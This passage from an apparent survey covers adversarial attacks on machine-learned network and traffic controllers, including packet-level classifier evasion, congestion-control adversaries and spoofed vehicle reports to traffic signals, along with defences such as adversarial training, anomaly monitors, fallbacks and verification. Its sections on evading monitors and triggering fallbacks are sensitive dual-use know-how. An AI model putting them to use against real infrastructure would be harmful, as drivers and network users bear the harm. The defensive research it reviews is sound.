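Many attack methods come from image recognition. They change the numbers in a recorded sample, but a real attacker has to send packets that produce those numbers.

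Zou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks*, tested 17 standard methods for fooling a neural network that detects ARP poisoning, an attack in which one machine on a local network falsely claims another's address. Nine of the methods produced a total of more than 500 altered records that fooled the detector. When the team turned these records into packets and sent them to a target machine, none of the attacks worked. Most of the packets from one method, whose output the team examined closely, were no longer ARP messages because the method had changed the field that identifies them. The team then built a method that changes only the fields an attacker can safely alter, and used it to carry out attacks that the detector missed.

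However, protocol rules alone may not protect a detector. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues made their attacks follow rules inferred from the data, such as that only TCP connections can carry TCP flags. The detectors still misclassified more than 95% of the altered records. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attempts succeeded. But a record can follow every rule even if no sequence of packets would both produce it and do what the attacker wants.

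### How PANTS works

PANTS, Jin and Apostolaki's program, combines an attack search with a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a list of conditions or reports that none exist. The search finds feature values that would fool the classifier, and the solver looks for real packets that would produce those values.

Suppose a connection has three gaps between packets, of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. The attacker can lengthen the first and third gaps by at most 12 milliseconds, which is 20% of the total time. The search might return a longest gap of 45 milliseconds and an average gap of 23 milliseconds as values that would fool the classifier.

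PANTS ranks the features by how much the search changed them and gives them to the solver one at a time. Raising the longest gap to 45 milliseconds would take 15 extra milliseconds, so the solver finds no solution and PANTS drops that condition. Raising the average gap to 23 milliseconds takes only 9 extra milliseconds, so the solver can return gaps of 10, 20 and 39. PANTS then runs this packet sequence through the real classifier, because meeting only some of the conditions may not be enough to fool it.

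Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS offline, on public recordings of traffic. The classifiers' tasks were to detect VPN connections, identify mobile apps and estimate the quality of video calls. One kind of attacker controlled a computer at one end of the connection and could delay, pad and add packets, within limits, while the other was on the path and could only delay packets.

Across all the tests, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%. The median was 19.57% for Amoeba, which uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, and 10.31% for BAP, which changes each packet separately. Success rates varied widely. Attackers who controlled an endpoint fooled some neural networks more than 80% of the time, and one network almost every time.

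Jin and Apostolaki give a higher figure in a summary on a Princeton blog, saying that research classifiers are 70.33% vulnerable to PANTS. They don't explain how they calculated this, and it may cover a different selection of tests. In the paper itself, "70%" is instead how much more likely PANTS was than Amoeba to find a successful attack.

### What PANTS training achieved

To harden a classifier, PANTS repeatedly attacks it, adds the resulting packet sequences to the original training data, and trains it further. PANTS also adds sequences that failed to fool the classifier, because these lie close to the decision boundary and help to place it more precisely.

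The quality of the attacks made a large difference. When Jin and Apostolaki used the same procedure with altered feature values that no solver had checked, the classifiers became no more robust. The usual form of adversarial training, which replaces the original examples with such altered ones, made the classifiers more robust but reduced their accuracy on normal traffic. Training with PANTS reduced accuracy only slightly. In app identification, for example, accuracy fell from 77–82%, depending on the model, to 74–81%.

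The next table compares training on PANTS's attacks with training on Amoeba's. The percentages appear to be relative reductions in the attack success rate, so 50% would mean, for example, a fall from 80% to 40%.

| Attacks used in training | Improvement against PANTS | Against Amoeba | Against BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Amoeba | 21% | 37% | 8% |

Training a classifier on PANTS's attacks protected it against Amoeba better than training it on Amoeba's own attacks did. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba tends to exploit one weakness repeatedly instead of finding new ones, which would give a classifier less to learn from.

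These results are more convincing than most because the attackers could adapt. The team ran PANTS again on each hardened classifier and trained a new Amoeba attacker against each one. One hardened neural network was still 72% more robust than the original against attackers that had twice the limits used in training and could also split packets. But some attacks succeeded against the hardened classifiers, and the team doesn't claim that the classifiers would resist every other method.

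### When both sides keep retraining

Wu and colleagues ran a longer contest, also on recorded traffic. A censor runs the classifier, and the attacker is a user trying to make a blocked application look like an allowed one. In each round, the user's program trained against the latest classifier, and the censor then trained a new classifier on the results.

The disguise worked 82.4% of the time at first and 43.5% after four rounds. The success rates of the two strongest older methods fell to about 17%. The censor gained less each round, cutting the disguise's success rate by 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and then 3.3 percentage points. If the gains kept shrinking in this way, the success rate would level off a little below 40%.

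That may be too pessimistic for the defender, because each new classifier trained only on the latest round of attacks. The user also had the unrealistic advantage of seeing the first 30 packets of a connection before choosing how to change any of them. Without that advantage, the disguise worked only 33.2% of the time, even before the censor retrained.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a much better result, but from a weaker test. It compared defences for intrusion detectors against eight kinds of attack. A group of detectors trained on attacks cut the average share that got through from 41% to 3%. However, Alatawi prepared the attacks on a separate neural network and didn't aim them at the hardened detectors. The detectors learned to recognise those attacks, but the test didn't measure how they would cope with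 an attacker who adapted to them. Most of the attacks also came from standard methods that Zou and colleagues couldn't turn into working packets.

### Retraining Orca

Chen and colleagues tried adversarial training on Orca, the learned congestion controller, in emulation. They took the already trained controller and trained it further on a mix of ordinary bandwidth traces and traces designed to make it fail. They report that Orca's utilisation on the adversarial trace rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and its queuing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds.

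Utilisation on ordinary traces changed by about one percentage point or less, but the average queuing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds on one set of synthetic traces. On recordings from real networks, the delay barely changed.

The results also depended heavily on how often Orca trained on a hostile trace:

| Share of hostile traces in training | Utilisation on the hostile trace | Utilisation on random traces |
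|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 57% | 34% |

With 10%, Orca got worse on both kinds of trace. With 80%, it handled the hostile trace well but used only a third of the available bandwidth on random ones. Chen and colleagues chose 20% after seeing these results, so the figure of 91.66% is the best of five attempts on the trace used to judge them. It is also uncertain how much performance the 20% version loses on random traces. It reached 91% in this comparison, down almost five points, but 95% in their main results, down only one point, and they don't explain the difference.

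They also report no new adversary trained against the improved Orca. This is a serious gap because the original Orca did worst on a trace built against another controller, so good performance on one hostile trace is weak evidence of good performance on others.

### Training road-traffic forecasts

Navigation services and signal controllers can also act on forecasts of speed or traffic volume at hundreds of road sensors. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, trained such a forecaster on attacks that altered 10% of the sensors, using a second program that learned which sensors to attack in each round. They then tested the forecaster on attacks that altered 20% of the sensors.

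All the tests used recorded Californian data:

| Average error | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, ordinary training | 1.78 mph | 6.42 mph |
| Speed, adversarial training | 1.80 mph | 2.02 mph |
| Volume, ordinary training | 22.4 vehicles per 5 minutes | 84.8 |
| Volume, adversarial training | 24.4 vehicles per 5 minutes | 25.7 |

The training removed most of the damage from these attacks. On days without an attack, it made speed forecasts about 1% less accurate and volume forecasts about 9% less accurate. This loss of accuracy matters if attacks are rare, since drivers would get slightly worse forecasts every day.

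Forecasters trained on attacks on a large share of the sensors fitted those examples too closely and became less robust, although the team had expected attacking more sensors to help. Choosing different sensors to attack each time worked better than always attacking the busiest points in the network.

The tests varied how the attacker chose sensors, but every attack used the same basic method as the training. The results may not hold for other kinds of bad data. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, a 2025 paper on a different forecaster, found that adversarial training helped slightly against random noise and had no clear benefit when data were missing.

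Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, tested the 2023 method against an attacker with the narrower aim of making one stretch of road look congested. The attacker controlled five sensors on that stretch and the ones next to them, and lowered their speed readings smoothly and together, as a real jam would. Zhang measured the error on that stretch alone, because an average over the whole network would hide it.

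With the same forecasting model and speed data as the 2023 study, the error under this attack was 41.1 mph without a defence and 39.7 mph with adversarial training. Across 15 combinations of model and data, adversarial training increased the error in five, reduced it by 3% to 27% in eight, and reduced it by about half or more in two. Zhang calls the training "nearly useless" against this attack, which is fair for most of the combinations but not for those last two.

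Training on false jams worked better, reducing the error from 41.1 to 14.3 mph in the same case. Zhang aimed new attacks at each hardened forecaster, so these figures account for an attacker who adapts. But the protection can weaken when the attack spreads to more sensors. For one forecaster, the error rose from 13.7 to 34.8 mph when the false slowdown extended to sensors three steps from the target instead of one.

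### False reports that nothing contradicts

Even training on exactly the right attack left an error of 14 mph, partly because a false jam can look just like a real one. In Zhang's example from a Californian freeway, traffic was moving at 68 mph, and the attacker lowered the readings by only about 10 mph, as if a jam were starting. The last column shows how long a five-mile trip would take at the predicted speed.

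| | Predicted speed | Time for five miles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual traffic | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes |
| Forecast with no defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes |
| Forecast after training on false jams | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes |

Adversarial training assumes that the right answer stays the same when the attacker changes the input. This causes a conflict if the changed input also occurs honestly with a different right answer. Suppose a set of readings normally means that traffic will soon slow to 30 mph, but an attacker can produce identical readings while traffic keeps moving at 65. The forecaster must give the same answer in both cases. If q is the share of such readings that are false, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is

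(1 − q) × 30 + q × 65

When one reading in a hundred is false, the best forecast is 30.35 mph, so the attacker gets almost exactly the false jam they wanted. If engineers make half of the training examples false, the best forecast rises to 47.5 mph, which is wrong by 17.5 mph whether the jam is real and traffic is moving at 30 mph or the jam is false and traffic is moving at 65 mph. Training on more false examples can reduce the error on false jams, but it increases the error on real ones because the system still has no way to distinguish them.

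The same applies to a traffic signal that detects queues only through vehicles' messages. If the messages for ten invented cars are identical to those from ten real ones, a controller trained to ignore the invented cars will also leave the real ones waiting at a red light.

Training becomes more useful when the input includes evidence that the attacker doesn't control. In the freeway example, Zhang added a program that compares each sensor with those upstream and downstream, and trained it to flag suspect readings for the forecaster. The forecast rose to 60.3 mph, closer to the true speed. This works less well as the attacker gains control of more sensors, because fewer unaltered readings are left to contradict the false ones. When the slowdown extended three steps from the target, the error was 32.8 mph with the program and 34.8 mph without it.

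Traffic classifiers can get more evidence by waiting for more packets. When Wu and colleagues let their classifier read 100 packets instead of 30, the disguise worked 26.1% of the time, down from 82.4%, because the user had altered only the first 30. This helped more than four rounds of retraining, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. Removing everything the user could alter, which left only the direction of each packet, cut the success rate to 2.74%. But the classifier's score on ordinary traffic then fell from 97 to 42 out of 100, because packet size and timing had also been the most useful features for classifying honest users' traffic.

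## Whether monitoring can catch manipulation and limit the damage

Zhang's program for comparing neighbouring road sensors is an anomaly monitor, a program that flags inputs or behaviour unlike those in past data. A monitor at a traffic signal could do three jobs. It could check the inputs, for example by flagging a report of a car stopped 200 metres back on an otherwise empty road. It could watch the controller's behaviour and raise an alarm if one road had received two thirds of the green time for an hour. Or it could limit what the controller may do, for example by ending every green after 60 seconds. A limit works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it also applies when there is no attack and a 70-second green might be right.

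### A driver and a supervisor

The external supervisor that Meier and colleagues propose does all three jobs. They compare it to supervising a self-driving car. The system that steers traffic is the driver, and a separate program decides which way it may turn:

1. The driver sends the supervisor its picture of the network, such as how congested each path is.
2. The supervisor compares this with a model of plausible conditions and estimates the risk that someone is feeding the driver false signals.
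3. It works out which changes would be safe and sends them back as an allowed range.
4. The driver acts freely within that range.

The supervisor runs outside the router, which has to process packets at full speed and has little computing power to spare.

For Blink, the plausibility check would use the timing of retransmissions. After a real failure, each sender waits for a timeout before retransmitting, and the timeout depends on that connection's round-trip time. Blink could measure round-trip times across many flows, predict when retransmissions should arrive, and treat a burst with the wrong timing as suspicious. To imitate a failure, the attacker would need to know the round-trip times of the legitimate flows. Meier and colleagues think these times are hard to learn, even for someone on the path. That seems optimistic, because someone who controls a busy link could measure many of them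 directly.

Pytheas could check how throughput varies within a group of viewers. If 10 out of 100 viewers report very low throughput and the rest report high, it could handle those 10 separately and leave the others alone. This would help even when an attacker actually slows down a few viewers. It would stop helping once attackers made up about half of the group, because there would be no way to tell from the reports which half was honest.

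PCC could check whether packet losses keep coinciding with its trials of faster and slower rates. It could also narrow its range of trial rates. With a maximum gap of 1% instead of 5%, an attack would cause swings only a fifth as large, but PCC would probably take longer to find the right rate on a noisy link.

Meier and colleagues tested none of these checks. Researchers have done more to test defences for traffic signals, where false data are easier to define.

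### Queue estimates that tolerate false reports

I-SIG's queue estimates are easy to distort because they depend on the farthest stopped car that sends messages. Ma, Zhang and Nejad, in *Secure Connected Vehicle-based Traffic Signal Systems Against Data Spoofing Attacks*, use every connected car in the queue instead. Each one gives its own estimate, which is roughly

queue length = r + b / ρ

where r is the car's place in the queue, b is the number of connected cars behind it, and ρ is the share of all vehicles that are connected. If a car is tenth in line with four connected cars behind it, and 40% of vehicles are connected, there are probably about ten vehicles behind it and 20 in the queue.

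Suppose that eight honest connected cars are spread evenly through this queue of 20, and an attacker claims to be 50th. The false car adds one to b for each honest car, which raises their estimates to about 22. The attacker's report gives an estimate of 50. The mean of the nine estimates is about 25 and the median is about 22, whereas I-SIG would have estimated 50. Ma and colleagues combine the estimates using a method that lies between the mean and the median and limits the influence of extreme values.

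In simulation, the attacker's ability to distort the estimate fell with this defence by 86.6% when one car reported a false position, 79.3% when two did and 70.4% when three did. Without an attack, the defence was about as accurate as I-SIG's method. When half of all vehicles were connected, the typical error was two cars in a queue of 20. The team allowed for an attacker who knows the defence by trying every combination of false positions and keeping the one that caused the largest error. However, they measured errors in queue length, not the delay to drivers.

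The method needs connected cars that send accurate data to outnumber those that send false data. If only 10% of vehicles are connected, a queue of 20 contains two accurate connected cars on average, and three cars sending false data can throw off the estimate about as badly as they throw off I-SIG. The method also raises no alarms, so it has no false alarms, but attackers can keep sending false data indefinitely.

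### Checking reports against roadside cameras

*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, checks what vehicles report against roadside cameras to identify false reports. The cameras cover about 90 metres, but the junction accepts radio messages from 300 metres away or more. Attackers on I-SIG usually place their false car near the far end of that range, beyond the cameras' view.

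Beyond the cameras' range, the detector relies on how people normally drive. A simple car-following model assumes that each driver copies the car in front after a short delay:

gap to the car in front = speed × reaction time + stopping distance

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 8 metres, the gap between cars is 23 metres. The detector starts from the last car the cameras can see and works backwards along the road, calculating where each car should be. It scores each car by how far its reported position is from the calculated one. It then takes the five most suspicious cars and reruns I-SIG's planning, leaving out one of them each time. If leaving out a car reduces the planned delay by more than a set threshold, the detector flags that car.

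The rerun is necessary because honest drivers also do unexpected things, such as changing lanes. The table shows the share of attacks the detector caught in simulation, depending on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The top row covers a false late arrival, and the others cover a false long queue.

| Share of vehicles connected | 7% false alarms | 3% | 1% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
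| 75% | 100% | 96% | 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 98% | 79% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 95% | 82% | 70% | 0% |

The detector is excellent when every vehicle is connected, which is decades away. Until then, operators have to accept either more missed attacks or more false alarms. The percentages are per signal decision, and the simulated junction made roughly one to two decisions a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 7% means four to nine false alarms an hour at a single junction.

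Shen and colleagues tested the detector only on the two original attacks on I-SIG, not on an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker might use two false cars that arrive late together. Leaving out either one would change the plan very little, because the other would still keep the light green, so the rerun might miss both.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for evidence of harm. In *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) train one neural network to predict from traffic images whether an attack is likely to cause congestion, and a second model to check from traffic flow whether congestion follows. They report an attack only when both models agree, and say that this works well in their experiments. An ordinary jam alone would not set off the alarm, but a real attack would set it off only after some drivers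 were already stuck.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a city's signals receive 1,000,000 reports a day, of which 100 are false. A monitor that catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 incorrect ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be right, even though the monitor is decent, because honest reports outnumber false ones by almost 10,000 to one.

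| Monitor | False reports caught | Honest reports flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of honest reports | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 99%, flags 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Catches 70%, flags 0.001% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

Flagging fewer honest reports changes the last column a great deal, even if the monitor then misses more attacks, while catching more false reports barely changes it.

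Operators can also combine alarms. A connected car sends about ten messages a second, so one car might send the 100 false reports in ten seconds. Ninety alarms about the same car would stand out from 1,000 scattered over the city. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest looking at several signal decisions together. False alarms are not independent, however, so three in a row would happen more often than the 0.03% of cases that a 7% false-alarm rate would otherwise imply. One cause the team identified is an honest driver who stops in an empty lane, waiting to cut into the queue next to it. This driver could set off an alarm at every decision until somebody lets them in.

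How much false alarms matter depends on how the alarms are handled. If an engineer spent five minutes on each of the 1,090 daily alarms, the checks would take 91 hours a day. If the signal ignored the flagged reports instead, it would lose one honest report in a thousand, which hardly matters.

Georgia's transport department may soon have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer attacks. It has worked with Georgia Tech since December 2025 on a proof of concept for detecting anomalies in the state's traffic network (gHale, 2026, *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection*). The equipment they are studying includes the controllers for gates on reversible highway lanes. Many false alarms might be acceptable there, because a missed attack could send cars towards oncoming traffic.

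### Handing control to a simpler rule

When an alarm goes off, a system can automatically switch to a controller that engineers trust more. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Pensieve, a learned bitrate algorithm for video. Their fallback was a simple hand-written rule that chooses picture quality based on how much video the player has already downloaded.

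They compared three signs that Pensieve was out of its depth:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A classifier trained on normal data checks whether recent download speeds resemble those in training.
- **Disagreement about what to do.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, each choose a picture quality, and the monitor measures how much their choices differ.
- **Disagreement about what will happen.** Five neural networks each predict how well playback will go under Pensieve, and the monitor measures how much the predictions differ.

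The monitor checks a series of recent readings, and the classifier must flag three inputs in a row before the fallback takes over, so that a single odd reading does not trigger it.

The team tested the monitors in emulation on six sets of network data, two recorded and four artificial. Pensieve beat the fallback every time it ran on the kind of data it had trained on. On the 30 combinations where training and test data differed, it usually did worse than the fallback, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three monitors improved its average and worst results on those combinations.

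Disagreement among the copies about what to do was the least useful sign, and its average result was worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in normal conditions and the team had to set the alarm threshold high. Checking for unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and worst-case results.

On familiar data, Pensieve did worse with a monitor than alone, though still better than the fallback. A more sensitive threshold would make this loss larger, and a less sensitive one would delay the switch to the fallback when conditions changed. The study did not include an attacker. An attacker who kept download speeds within the usual range could avoid the input check, and CCLab's adversaries found harmful conditions for Orca within the range of bandwidths used to train Canopy, a closely related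 system.

### Correcting one decision at a time

More recent monitors change only the learned controller's risky decisions. Hè and colleagues built one from the failures that their search had found in Sage, Pensieve and Park. For each failure, they compared what the learned controller did with what the best hand-written one did in the same conditions. A program then turned the differences into short rules that make the controller more cautious or more aggressive, and its decision stands when no rule applies. For example, a rule for Sage might raise the sending rate slightly when packet loss is higher than in 95% of ordinary traffic but delay is low.

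The first set of rules closed about 80% of Sage's gap to the best hand-written controller in emulation. In simulation, the rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve and 79% for Park. Unlike retraining, they also slightly improved performance on ordinary traffic. Checking them took less than one of the ten milliseconds Sage has for each decision.

The team then ran the search again on the protected controllers, learned new rules from the failures this exposed, and repeated the process. This makes it one of the few tests in which the adversary could adapt to the monitor. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%, though the search may have missed worse conditions.

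The search also changed the network itself rather than falsifying measurements. It scored one connection at a time, so it could not show whether a rule that makes Sage send more aggressively takes bandwidth from other users. Someone who wanted Sage to take that bandwidth could try to cause just enough packet loss to trigger the rule. Hè and colleagues leave fairness between connections to later work.

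*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) describes a similar monitor for video over Starlink satellite links. It overrides a learned algorithm's choice of picture quality only when that choice breaks a verified safety rule. With one learned algorithm, 12.3% of sessions had severe stalls under a fixed rule. A rule that became stricter in risky conditions reduced this to 11.0%, but it lowered the overall quality score by about 1% and intervened slightly more often. Such a monitor can request smaller video files but can't speed up a poor satellite link.

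### Proving what a controller will do

A limit can also be part of a controller's design. Orca's neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the congestion window is

window = 4^a × Cubic's window

Whatever the inputs, the congestion window stays between a quarter of Cubic's and four times Cubic's. This limit works without a monitor and an attacker can't get around it, but it is loose, because a window a quarter of the right size could leave most of a link unused.

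*Canopy* aims for tighter limits and proves them mathematically. An earlier version of the paper, *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), starts from Orca and chooses properties that a sensible controller should have. On a scale from 0 to 1, the window must not grow if recent queuing delays have all been above 0.75, and must not shrink if they have all been below 0.25. In a separate version of the controller, an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

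The proof works by passing whole ranges of inputs through the neural network instead of single numbers. Suppose a simple controller changes its window by x₂ − 2x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the last two delays and both lie between 0.75 and 1. The largest result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the smallest is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Both are negative, so the window shrinks for every pair of delays in the range, including untested pairs.

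In a real network with many layers, the calculated ranges become too wide. If two neurons both output x, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only their ranges gives a range of −0.25 to 0.25. Dividing the input range into five slices narrows this to between −0.05 and 0.05. Yang and colleagues used five slices in training and 50 in testing. During training, they rewarded the controller partly for how close it came to a complete proof.

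Even so, the proofs covered only some of the controller's decisions. In emulation, the rule for long delays was proven across the whole range at 50% to 66% of time steps, and the rule for short delays at 62% to 71%. These shares were roughly two to six times as high as Orca's. A proof can fail because the calculated range is too wide, even if the controller would never break the rule, but an attacker could still search the unproven cases for violations.

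A successful proof covers every attacker who stays within its assumptions, including one who knows all about the proof. But the assumptions are narrow. The proofs let only the delay measurements vary and keep throughput, loss and the other inputs at their observed values. Neither of the two delay rules covers delays that stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Each proof is also about a single decision, so it can't rule out a series of individually acceptable decisions that add up to a bad result. Ruling that out would require a model of how the network responds, which Hè and colleagues consider impractical for a real system.

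The proof also can't show whether someone has manipulated the delays. An attacker on the path can hold packets back to keep the measured delay above 0.75, and the proven rule then guarantees that the window won't grow.

### Turning the monitor against the system

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to stay just below its threshold, as with the slow poisoning that ANTIDOTE was built to resist, but the monitor can still limit the damage. For example, Shen and colleagues' detector flags cars according to the delay they add, so a single false car has to do less harm at each decision to avoid being flagged.

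Attackers can also trigger the fallback to a fixed timetable on purpose. In the Cologne simulation, a roadside attacker who could add up to ten cars per lane raised the average wait to between 15 and 17 seconds, still far below the 39 seconds under a fixed timetable. A monitor that switched to the timetable in response would have more than doubled the wait, and the attacker could have caused that delay just by acting suspiciously from time to time.

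The choice of fallback therefore matters as much as the monitor. An actuated signal with detectors buried in the road would probably do much better than a timetable, and the attacker's radio messages would not affect it. The monitor should also weigh the likely harm from the attack against the harm from switching. At the Cologne junction, it should have kept the learned controller running under the roadside attack, and switched to the timetable only for the attacker who could change every input and raise the wait to 56 seconds.

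Finally, an attacker can exploit the time that checking takes. Shen and colleagues' detector needs just over 15 seconds of computing on a small, cheap computer, plus about 6 seconds of camera footage to see which unconnected vehicles arrive. The shortest stage of the signal's plan lasts 22 seconds, so the detector barely keeps up, and the signal may already be using a plan based on a false report when the alarm comes. Shen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the attack takes about 18 minutes to cause serious congestion. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to cause congestion, but a driver who only wants one early green light will be through the junction before the alarm. The city could revoke the car's security certificate afterwards, but with several false alarms an hour, the city would also punish honest drivers.

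Blink has even less time because it is meant to reroute traffic quickly after a failure. If it waited two seconds for a supervisor's approval on a path carrying 10 gigabits per second, each real failure would lose an extra 2.5 gigabytes of data. If it didn't wait, an attacker could divert the traffic for those two seconds, perhaps repeatedly. Meier and colleagues suggest that engineers may have to decide case by case which actions can go ahead without approval. For example, a signal might extend a green by five seconds immediately but wait for the cameras before extending it by thirty.
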